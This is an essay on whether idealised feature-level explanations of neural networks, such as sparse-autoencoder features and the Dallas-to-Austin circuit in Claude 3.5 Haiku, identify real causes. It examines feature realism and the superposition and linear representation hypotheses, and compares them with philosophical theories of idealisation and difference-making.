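# Idealised feature-level explanations of neural networks and whether they explain causally

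## What a feature-level explanation says and what it idealises

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Engineers choose a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, rather than writing them by hand. Even the people who built a network usually cannot say why it gave a particular output, because almost no weight means anything alone, though they can inspect every one. Mechanistic interpretability research looks for the reason in the network's internal workings. Since about 2023, much of this research has produced feature-level explanations, which explain an output by citing features and their effects on one another instead of individual weights. A feature is, roughly, an internal unit that represents one property of the input, such as being about Texas.

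Feature-level explanations simplify the network, and the people who produce them are open about it. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what this implies. Some think the features are, at least approximately, the network's real working parts. Others compare them to the ideal gas, a fiction that still explains how real gases behave. Critics think the simplification distorts the causes it is supposed to describe.

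### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and produces one new token at a time. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It might do this through a memorised link between the two cities. It might also identify Texas as an intermediate step, without writing the word.

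To find out which, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million features, and traced which active features raised or lowered which others as the model produced "Austin". They labelled each feature after reading samples of text that activated it, then grouped features with related labels by hand. In the resulting diagram, features for "Dallas" promote features for "Texas", features for "capital" promote features for "say a capital", and both of the promoted groups promote a group labelled "say Austin". The diagram also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

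The diagram describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested its explanation on Haiku itself. When they set the "Dallas" features to a negative multiple of their normal value, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku gave completions that were not capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

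On this explanation, Haiku produced "Austin" because "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and these, together with features for capitals, activated features that make the word "Austin" more likely. The explanation is short, and someone who has never seen a weight matrix can follow it. It is also one of the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases they captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

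### Activations, neurons and directions

Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. At each layer, a transformer holds a list of d numbers for each token, called the activation, which we can picture as an arrow h in a space of d dimensions. Each layer adds to this activation the outputs of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's activation at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the output of the classic MLP as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. A neuron is one entry of σ(W₁h + b₁). It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in h, passes the sum through a simple function σ (one common choice turns negative values into zero), and then adds a fixed arrow, its column of W₂, in proportion to the result.

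A neuron therefore corresponds to one axis of the space in which the MLP works. A direction is more general because it is a vector φ of length one that can combine many axes. The dot product φ·h measures how far the activation h extends along it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, such directions are the right units of meaning, so an activation is approximately a weighted sum of them, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each α is the strength of one property. The strong version of the hypothesis applies this to all properties and the weak version only to some. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

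Feature-level explanations use directions rather than individual neurons because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties, whereas a monosemantic unit responds to only one. In a well-known case, a neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron, though the obvious unit of computation, is not a natural unit for human understanding, and instead used directions found by training a second network.

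The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three properties as arrows of length 1 in the plane, at 120 degrees to one another. Each arrow has a dot product of −½ with the other two. If only the first property is present, the readout is 1 for the first arrow and −½ for the others, and a threshold that discards negative values leaves exactly the right answer. If the first two properties are present together, the readout for each is ½ when it should be 1, so the scheme works well as long as few properties occur at once. At least one of the two neurons must respond to more than one property, because three arrows cannot each have their own axis. With hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a great many arrows can be nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps can be much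 smaller.

This remains a hypothesis about large models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise without any crowding. For instance, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a layer's features might be perpendicular to one another but not line up with the neurons. In late 2026 researchers also challenged the premise that neurons are hard to read. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that most neurons, even in very large models, are legible. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as at what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on a prompt about who wrote the last of the four Gospels and also on one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks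 passwords. In both cases the neuron adds "John", so it contributes the same concept even though the prompts are unrelated. In their samples a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as learned features.

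If these results hold up, they change which units an explanation should cite, but the question about idealisation remains. An account of the Dallas answer built from neurons would still label each unit it cites, add up the units' separate effects, and leave most units out.

### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is used both for parts of a network and for the things a network represents, and confusing the two muddles causal questions. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by the philosopher Iwan Williams, documents this confusion in the field's founding papers. A 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues describes features as "connected by weights", which makes them parts of the network, but also describes neurons as "recognizing dog related features, including heads", which makes features parts of dogs. A 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues mostly uses the word for things such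 as the colour red or a dog snout, but occasionally for directions in activation space.

Philosophers of mind commonly distinguish a vehicle, the internal item that carries information, from its content, which is what the information is about. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that asking which contents a model represents leads to different research from asking which neurons or directions carry them. A causal explanation has to start with the vehicle, because a direction in activation space that represents Texas can change what later layers compute, while Texas itself does nothing inside the computer. It is therefore clearest to call the direction the "feature" and Texas the "property".

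A feature can carry information about a property without representing it. Millière and Buckner illustrate this in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* with block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond represents nothing. Following mainstream theories of representation, they also require that the activation pattern influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and that misrepresentation be possible. Without the possibility of error, a "Texas" feature that fires on a passage about Oklahoma would simply stand for "Texas or Oklahoma" rather than misrepresent the passage.

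Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature requires its activation to be both predictive of its concept and causally relevant to it. Others use the term more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes common usage in the field as covering any meaningful piece of information that one can extract from activations, so a feature in this sense might have no causal effect.

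### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give its usual form. An encoder turns the activation h into a longer list of m numbers,

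z = f(h),

most of which are zero. A decoder rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = b + Dz,

where b is a constant offset and D is a matrix with one column per feature. The columns are the feature directions, and together they make up the dictionary. Each entry of z gives the strength of one feature on this input. Training adjusts f, D and b to make the following quantity small on average over a large body of text:

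L = ‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λΩ(z).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. Ω(z) penalises using many features, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In the original version, Ω is the sum of the absolute values of z. Counting the non-zero entries would measure the number of features used more directly, but the count is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient can't guide training. Researchers tend to fix the columns of D at length one. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every entry of z and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making z sparser.

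Whatever the sum fails to capture is the reconstruction error,

e = h − (b + Dz),

and the network under study runs on the whole of h, including e.

The loss rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active features. No term measures whether a feature has one meaning, and the layers after h do not appear in the formula, so a direction that the network never uses counts as much as one that decides the answer. The sparsity penalty can even favour merging properties with different meanings. Suppose two properties have perpendicular directions and always occur together, each at strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2. One merged feature, pointing halfway between them with strength √2, gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of about 1.41. The merged feature therefore has the lower loss, even if later layers use the two properties for different things. As Lamsiyah and colleagues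 put it, recovering a specified underlying structure is a separate endpoint from what the objective rewards.

The features in the Dallas example come from a relative of the SAE called the cross-layer transcoder, which is described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Each of its features reads the activation at one layer and helps to predict the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. The training loss is again squared error plus a sparsity penalty, but the transcoder is trained to reproduce what the MLPs do, whereas an SAE is trained only to reconstruct an activation. When Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts.

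Researchers can close this gap for a single prompt by adding the missing part back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and holding the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The substitute then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge from it away from that point.

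### Three assumptions

Reading the Dallas diagram as an account of what happened inside Haiku requires three assumptions, none of which is strictly true.

One idealisation is that each feature has a single meaning. The label "Texas" has to describe everything the feature responds to and everything it does. Lindsey and colleagues call their short labels very rough interpretations that miss considerable detail.

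The diagram also treats features as independent. This means that their contributions add together, and that a researcher can change one feature without changing the others or their effects. In the graphs behind the diagram, this holds partly by construction, because the method freezes attention and some other non-linear steps so that the input to each feature is exactly the sum of the arrows leading into it. In the real network these steps are not frozen, and when features overlap, changing one also changes the values measured for the others.

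The final assumption is completeness, meaning that the listed features leave out nothing important. The published picture simplifies the network in several ways. The error nodes represent computation that has no interpretation. Because attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows which information moved between tokens but not why. Pruning then typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which researchers reduce to a few boxes by grouping them by hand.

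An idealisation assumes something known to be false, as when a physicist treats a surface as frictionless. Merely leaving something out, as a road map leaves out trees, involves no false claim. Leaving e out of a drawing is therefore only an omission, but reasoning as though e made no difference to the answer, when we know it makes some, is an idealisation. Philosophers of science have well-developed theories of how far such false assumptions can serve a causal explanation.

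### Causes as things that make a difference

Whether the Dallas account states causes depends on what a cause is. Interpretability researchers who address this question tend to borrow the philosopher James Woodward's interventionism. As Millière and Buckner state it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, with all other variables held fixed. An intervention in this sense sets X from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and affects Y only through X. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but forcing its needle down does not bring rain, whereas lowering the air pressure may change the weather.

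An old objection is that this account is circular, because intervening is itself a way of causing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* has a section on this objection. Woodward replies that the account was never meant to reduce causation to something else. It spells out what a causal claim commits someone to, which is enough to make the claim testable.

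Neural networks suit this approach unusually well because a researcher can run a network again on the same prompt, set any internal number to a new value and see how the output changes. This lets researchers ask about a single event. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* defines a counterfactual query as asking how an output would have differed under another intervention, given the input and output actually observed and with other external factors fixed. An example is whether Haiku would have said "Austin" on this prompt if the "Texas" features had been off.

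A neuron's value is a number that the network computes, whereas an SAE feature exists only in the SAE's rewriting of h. To set a feature's value, a researcher therefore has to edit h. The careful way is to replace h with h + D(z′ − z), where z′ is the list z with the feature's new value in it. This changes the feature's contribution and leaves e in place, so that damage from poor reconstruction is not mistaken for an effect of the feature.

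Causal claims also hold only within a range. A spring pulled twice as hard stretches twice as far, up to the point at which it deforms. This rule explains the spring's length within that limit, even though it is not a universal law. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, made this central to explanation, arguing that a generalisation with exceptions can still explain if it stays true under some range of interventions. Whether a causal claim holds can also depend on background conditions. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes a hypothetical woman, Samantha, in a deeply racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. Her genes make a difference to whether she can read, because with genes for lighter skin she would have gone to school. In a society that schooled everyone, this dependence would disappear. The claim about her genes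 is true, but only against that background, and anyone who leaves the background out will misunderstand the case.

The same goes for "the 'Texas' features caused 'Austin'". The swap experiments support this claim for this prompt and for edits of certain sizes. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in features for places that are not US states, they sometimes had to inject them more strongly to change the answer, and they suggest these features fit the circuit less naturally. Such cases may be near the limit of the range in which the claim holds. They describe their cases as existence proofs and do not guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere.

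### Predicting, controlling and explaining

A feature can help predict a network's output without causing it, and changing a feature can affect the output without explaining how the network ordinarily behaves. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with sentiment. Suppose that a model classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and that an SAE finds a feature that is active on the favourable ones. An observer can use the feature to predict the model's verdict, even if the feature doesn't cause it. Adding the feature to the activation may make the model classify a bad review as favourable, which gives the observer some control over the verdict. Neither result settles whether the model used that feature to reach its verdict on an unedited review. For that, the feature must mediate the decision at the strengths it normally takes and along the route that the network normally uses.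 A strong enough intervention might change the verdict through a route that the network doesn't otherwise use.

Conversely, Barez and colleagues warn that finding a mechanism and validating it causally does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour. Networks have redundant parts, so when a researcher disables one, others may compensate. A test that only removes the part would then not reveal that it was a real cause of the original output.

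The word "mechanistic" in "mechanistic interpretability" can be confusing because it has two senses, which Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish in *Mechanistic?*. The narrow technical sense requires causal claims about what happens between input and output, while the broad sense covers any inspection of a model's internals. Correlating a feature with kinds of text is mechanistic only in the broad sense.

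That may be enough for some purposes. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards work with more immediate uses in safety, including catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its root causes. A warning signal can be useful if it only predicts misbehaviour, but tracing root causes requires finding out what made the model act as it did.

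The Dallas account belongs with the second kind of work. It is meant to explain why Haiku answered "Austin", and interventions on the model had largely the effects it predicted. But it assumes that each feature has one meaning, that features act separately, and that together they capture everything that matters, and Haiku does not work that way. Can an account that rests on false assumptions still identify the causes of the answer?

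## The view that features are the network's real working parts

Realists about features think that an idealised feature-level explanation can explain causally. They hold that a network computes with features, so on their view an account that cites the right features cites real causes. They attribute whatever is false in the account to crude tools, and think better tools will remove it.

The superposition hypothesis gives the clearest picture of how features could be a network's real working parts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) suggest that a small network carries out a "noisy simulation" of a much larger one, in which only a few neurons are active at a time. Each feature has its own neuron in the imagined larger network, but in the real network the features overlap and interfere. If this is right, an explanation should describe the larger network and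 treat the interference as noise. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that finding similar features in different models favoured the first view.

### Directions, meanings and coverage

Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, called the strongest version of this view the "strong feature hypothesis" in 2024 and pointed out that it combines several distinct claims. One is that the network stores every variable it uses as a linear direction. Another is that each direction stands for one property that a person can understand on its own. A third is that a long enough catalogue of these directions would describe the whole computation.

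Any of these could be true without the others. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and a network might store a similar counter along a single direction. Nobody could tell what that direction stood for by reading the text that activates it, because the counter corresponds to nothing in the text. A concept can also be easy to understand without having its own direction. Suppose a network stores the days of the week as seven points around a circle. No single direction can represent "day of the week", because Tuesday and Sunday, for example, have the same value along the direction through Monday.

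Coverage alone is easy to achieve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that every output already has one complete explanation, the full record of every number the network computed to produce it. This record amounts to a formal proof that the input gives the output, but it needs no features and doesn't help anyone understand the computation.

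Smith held that the strongest forms of the claims about format and meaning together imply coverage. Even these seem too weak to imply it, because a catalogue lists variables, and a computation also needs rules for getting from one variable to the next. The distinctions between the claims matter because researchers have much better evidence for some than for others.

### What a direction is

The claim about format is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, all but 16 from 2024 or 2025. They credit Smith with distinguishing this form from the weak form, which covers only some features.

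The strong form is easy to test, and it looks false as stated. Lee and colleagues list studies that found days and months arranged in circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, numbers arranged in a spiral in three models doing two-digit addition, and token positions arranged in concentric layers in an older type of network. A realist can retreat slightly to the wording in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), where the strong form covers "all or the vast majority" of features, which leaves room for a few circles. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) disputes the evidence from circles, having found that they can arise when a network compresses and rebuilds features that are each one-dimensional. But it also found that some features encode values such as coordinates, which fits badly with another common reading of "linear", in which doubling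 a feature's strength doubles what it represents.

The weak form has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues argue that it hardly deserves to be called a hypothesis, because nothing could refute it. Finding a linear feature for gender gives no evidence about whether the next feature is linear, and a result for one model does not carry over to its successor.

Realists and sceptics can interpret the same evidence differently, as work on an Othello-playing network shows. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of Othello games, then tried to read the board from its activations using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a direction in the activations. Probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, so the board seemed not to be stored linearly. Nanda and colleagues then probed for "my" pieces and "your" pieces instead, and accuracy reached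 99%. A realist would conclude that the earlier probes did poorly because the researchers had described the board in the wrong terms. A sceptic would reply that if every failure can be blamed on probing for the wrong property, no failure counts against the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues propose stating the model, layer, property and data in advance, and this seems right because it replaces a general claim with many specific ones, each of which might be false.

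There is a further difficulty for anyone who wants causes. A property can have one direction for writing and another for reading, a distinction that *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws between linear representation and linear accessibility. Suppose that a network adds (1, 0) to the activation in proportion to how much a text is about cats, x, and adds (0.6, 0.8) in proportion to how happy it is, y. The activation is then

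h = (x + 0.6y, 0.8y).

The dot product of h with the cat direction (1, 0) is x + 0.6y, which depends partly on happiness. The dot product with (1, −0.75) is exactly x. So a researcher who wants to make the text more about cats should add (1, 0), while a later layer that responds only to cats must take the dot product with (1, −0.75). A claim that "the cat direction" caused something could therefore refer to either direction. Lee and colleagues describe a theory by Park and colleagues that unites the measuring and intervening directions under a suitable choice of geometry, but its proofs apply only to a model's last layer.

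### *Towards Monosemanticity*

The experiments that made feature realism popular began with Bricken and colleagues' study of a very small transformer, with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs on the MLP's activations for 8 billion data points, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features closely. The median neuron scored 0 on their rubric, meaning that the human annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median sample of a feature's activity scored 12, and any score above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

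They wanted a dictionary in which a person could say when each feature is active, each feature's effects on later computation fit that description, and the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. SAE training ignores a feature's effects, so checking whether they matched what activates the feature was a real test, and the features they examined in detail passed it. They called these features "functionally specific causal units".

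The causal claim was unusually easy to check in this model because only a nearly linear step separates the features from the output. For the same reason, the result provides little evidence about how one feature causes another across dozens of layers.

The paper also contains an argument that should worry realists. Suppose a network has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't, and every input has exactly one of four equally common properties, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for property A, the network gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A or B, the network always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although nothing is in superposition. No better dictionary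 could separate A from B here, because the network does not distinguish them, so some of the mixing of meanings might be a property of the network rather than a flaw in the dictionary.

### *Scaling Monosemanticity*

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released that March. They trained three SAEs on activations from its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

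The best-known feature fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its maximum normal value, the model started to identify itself as the bridge. Another feature fires on errors in computer code, such as the misspelt variable "rihgt" or a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Holding it at three times its maximum made the model report an error in correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

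These demonstrations are real evidence, because the researchers had labelled the features by looking only at what activated them, and the labels then predicted the effects of intervening on prompts where the features were inactive. But a feature never reaches ten times its maximum value on ordinary text, so the bridge experiment proves that the direction can push the output towards the bridge without showing what it does at normal values. Similarly, Templeton and colleagues turned a feature for hatred and slurs up to twenty times its maximum and got racist text, but noted that this did not mean the model would write such text when running normally.

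Their less famous experiments come closer to explaining ordinary behaviour, because they tested features that were active at their normal strengths. They gave the model the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and removed active features one at a time, to see which removals most reduced its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Several of these were far from the most active. The Lakers feature ranked 70th in strength and the California feature 97th. On a similar question about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The researchers said that the example was somewhat cherry-picked.

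The dictionaries were incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The researchers found that a dictionary tends to include a concept only if the concept is common enough. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion features in use. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of all the features, and that finding the rest by the same method would take much more computing power than training the model had. They also had no independent standard for judging whether a dictionary was correct, and they described the theory of features and superposition as useful but not yet well tested.

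Together, the two papers make a good case that many intelligible directions exist and that some of them affect the output, but neither paper supports the whole strong feature hypothesis.

### Triggers and effects

Both papers mostly label a feature by what activates it. A feature can also be defined by what it does to the output, and the two definitions can give very different impressions of the same feature. For example, one feature in the one-layer model fires on the word "the" in writing about materials science, which seems a bizarre thing for a network to detect. The feature no longer seems strange when it is described as making words such as "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering" more likely to come next, since that is most often useful in writing about materials science.

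Defining a feature by its effects makes good sense in a one-layer model, because the MLP's activations are almost the same thing as its changes to the output. In a deep model, most features act through later layers, and a feature's effect may depend on what those layers are doing, so there is no fixed list of words to define it by. Templeton and colleagues listed a mismatch between triggers and effects as one way their method could mislead, but said they had seen no evidence of it. Individual neurons do show such mismatches. For example, one neuron adds "John" on unrelated prompts.

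A causal explanation needs a description of what triggers a feature and a description of what it does downstream, and the two must agree. In the Dallas case, the "Texas" features appear first as an effect of "Dallas" and then as a cause of "Austin". What triggers them justifies the label in the first step, and what they do downstream justifies it in the second. If the two descriptions disagreed, "Texas" would mean different things in the two steps, and the steps would not form a causal chain from "Dallas" to "Austin".

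### Smith's objections

Smith accepted that networks contain many intelligible directions, and doubted that everything a network does is made of them.

One objection is that it is unclear what counts as a single property. "Dog" might be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and if the world isn't divided into simple concepts, we have no reason to expect one direction for each. A larger dictionary doesn't settle this. If a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape, a large SAE could instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". It would reconstruct the activations well but hide that the model handles colour separately from shape, which we would need to know to predict the effect of changing the colour alone. In the extreme case, an SAE could have one feature for every training example.

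Smith's other main objection, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't explicitly store. AlphaZero, a chess program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. When it prefers one move to another after a deep search, some variable records the result, but there may be no variable for the reason, which is spread over the whole search. The view also risks a regress. If a model recognises Arabic using an "Arabic" feature, we can ask how that feature recognises Arabic, and at some point the answer has to be a process rather than another feature that already contains the answer.

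One reply to Smith was that nobody could yet tell whether a network departs from linear directions or uses directions that no human can understand. Smith answered that a mechanism that had a clear job but was hard to describe in terms of directions would be evidence against the hypothesis. The circular representation of the days of the week is at least a candidate. Another participant asked whether MLPs, which are non-linear by design, weren't already obvious examples. Smith replied that the superposition picture treats an MLP as working approximately on directions and everything else it does as noise, and that people should have been more suspicious of this hypothesis. There was also an argument in favour of directions. A layer that makes a yes-or-no decision with a flat boundary has a direction perpendicular to that boundary, so we should expect many separate directions wherever a network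 makes many such decisions about things that can combine freely. This is a good reason to expect directions in some parts of a network, but not throughout it.

Smith later wished the essay had said outright that the hypothesis was wrong. Smith thought the regress refuted any version that gives each feature a single meaning, and that the claim about directions alone was easier to defend but still doubtful.

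The regress seems less damaging than that to a modest realist, who can hold that features are working parts without holding that a list of them explains the network. The Dallas diagram shows both the Texas feature and what activates it, and the weights show how. The argument from unstored knowledge is harder to answer, because it implies that even a perfect catalogue of features would omit some causes of a network's behaviour.

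### Explanations already inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give realism a more philosophical defence. They start from the fact that trained networks generalise, meaning that the networks do well on inputs they have never seen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can do this only if it has learned some structure in its training data, and that its internal computations over that structure are the reason for its outputs. They call the ideal description of these computations the network's "ur-explanation", and they see the job of mechanistic interpretability as extracting it.

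They therefore hold explanations to a strict standard of faithfulness. An explanation that predicts only the right outputs is behaviourally faithful. To be what they call explanatorily faithful, it must also predict the activations at each layer. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), summarises their four requirements for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It must be model-level, meaning that it is about the network and not the software around it, such as the procedure that picks a word from the network's probabilities. It must be ontic, meaning that it refers to real entities within the model. It must also be causal-mechanistic, giving a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect, and falsifiable.

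Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the view that features are real by adapting an old argument from the philosophy of science. Theories that posit electrons make very accurate predictions, which would be a miracle if nothing like electrons existed. Similarly, they argue, the success of neural networks would be a miracle if the networks' internal representations matched nothing in the world. It would also be a miracle if a researcher's explanation predicted a network's activations layer after layer without roughly matching the ur-explanation. They conclude that we should be "realists about features, as variables of computation".

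The second use of the argument requires a very successful explanation. They point to one, an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic, and admit that other explanations do less well layer by layer. The dictionaries for large models are also less successful. Capturing 65% of the variance in one layer is an achievement, but it would not take a miracle for a reconstruction to do that even if its features were not the network's real working parts. Plausible explanations can also conflict. The companion paper cites two apparently valid explanations of how the same model does the same algorithmic task, and their mechanisms are inconsistent.

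It is unclear whether an idealised feature can be ontic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast ontic explanations with "epistemic" ones, which make something understandable using idealisations that may not correspond to reality. In their example, someone explains that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation includes causes and steps, but it fails to be ontic because the aether doesn't exist.

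A feature meets the existence requirement in an interesting sense only if it is a quantity that later layers depend on. Unlike the aether, every direction in activation space exists in the sense that an activation has some component along it, but this is equally true of a direction chosen at random. Some features probably meet the stricter requirement, such as the California feature whose removal weakened "Sacramento". A feature that merges two properties, which the sparsity penalty can encourage, would not meet it if later layers use the properties separately.

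In the harder, intermediate cases, the network uses something close to the direction, but the label is too neat or the direction is slightly off. A strict reading of the ontic requirement rules out these features, along with nearly everything researchers have found in large models. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask only that explanations describe the network's mechanisms approximately. On this lenient reading, a feature can be a real part of the network even if its description is partly false. A realist who accepts this can no longer claim that the mess comes entirely from the tools, and has to say which falsehoods an explanation can contain while still identifying the causes correctly.

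## How idealised models give causal explanations in science

Scientists often explain things with models they know to be partly false. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as points, and biologists explain how a trait spread by treating a population as infinitely large. Philosophers of science disagree about which falsehoods a causal explanation can contain, and some writers now apply their theories to neural networks.

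Idealisation, unlike omission, involves a false claim, and scientists can't always avoid making one by leaving out the detail. Anyone who calculates a pressure from the motion of molecules has to assume something about their size, and zero is the simplest assumption. Angela Potochnik gives an example from biology in *Abandoning Veritism*. Biologists who use game theory to explain how cooperation evolved must assume something about inheritance, so they assume, falsely, that strategies spread exactly in proportion to their success. In doing so, they imply that the real system of inheritance, whatever its details, does not stop the species from following the pattern in which cooperation pays.

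### Three kinds of idealisation

Philosophers had long disagreed about what idealisation is and what justifies it. Michael Weisberg responded in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) by dividing it into Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealisation. In *Idealization* (2014), Elliott-Graves and Weisberg maintain that the three kinds share no single concept and that each has its own justification.

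A Galilean idealisation is a false assumption that makes a problem easier to solve and that scientists expect to remove later. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum, 2π√(L/g), is exact only for a vanishingly small swing. It gives 2.01 seconds for a pendulum one metre long. If the pendulum swings 20 degrees to each side, the true period is about 0.8% longer. A physicist who needs the extra accuracy can correct for the width of the swing, and then for the air.

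A minimalist idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference to the result. The usual example is the ideal gas model, which explains why a gas's pressure doubles when its volume halves. Scientists don't plan to remove the model's false assumptions, because a more detailed model would add only irrelevant causes.

Scientists who use multiple-models idealisation build several incompatible models of one thing and don't expect to end up with a single best one. For example, physicists can model an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid or as a rigid shell (Elgin 2022, *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*). Each model brings out some features of the nucleus and hides others. Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, objects that this category misdescribes ensemble modelling, one of the most important uses of many models in current science. In ensemble modelling, researchers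 run a group of models together and compare or combine their results.

Love and Nathan (2015) point out in *The Idealization of Causation in Mechanistic Explanation* that Galilean and minimalist idealisation can produce the same model. A student might use the ideal gas law because the alternatives are tedious, and a theorist might use it because they believe nothing else matters to the result. Only the theorist is making a claim about causes, and this claim could be wrong even if the student's calculations are correct.

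### Strevens on difference-makers

Michael Strevens gives the best-known defence of minimalist idealisation in *Depth* (2011), a summary of a book with the same title. Its main idea is that a causal explanation should include only the factors that make a difference to whether the thing being explained happens.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out a procedure for finding these factors. Suppose a stone has broken a window. We start with every physical influence on the event, such as the stone's exact mass, speed and spin, the structure of the glass, and the faint pull of the Moon. We arrange these influences as premises that logically imply that the window broke, with the steps of the argument following the steps of the causal process. We then delete or weaken each premise as far as we can while the conclusion still follows, and whatever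 we cannot delete is a difference-maker. In this case, we can delete the Moon's pull and replace the stone's exact mass and speed with a range of masses and speeds great enough to break glass of that sort.

This weakening can go too far. "A stone or a sonic boom hit the window" also implies that the window broke, and it is weaker than either claim alone, but it is a poor explanation. Strevens therefore requires the possibilities covered by a premise to be physically similar. Critics doubt that physics provides an objective measure of similarity for this purpose.

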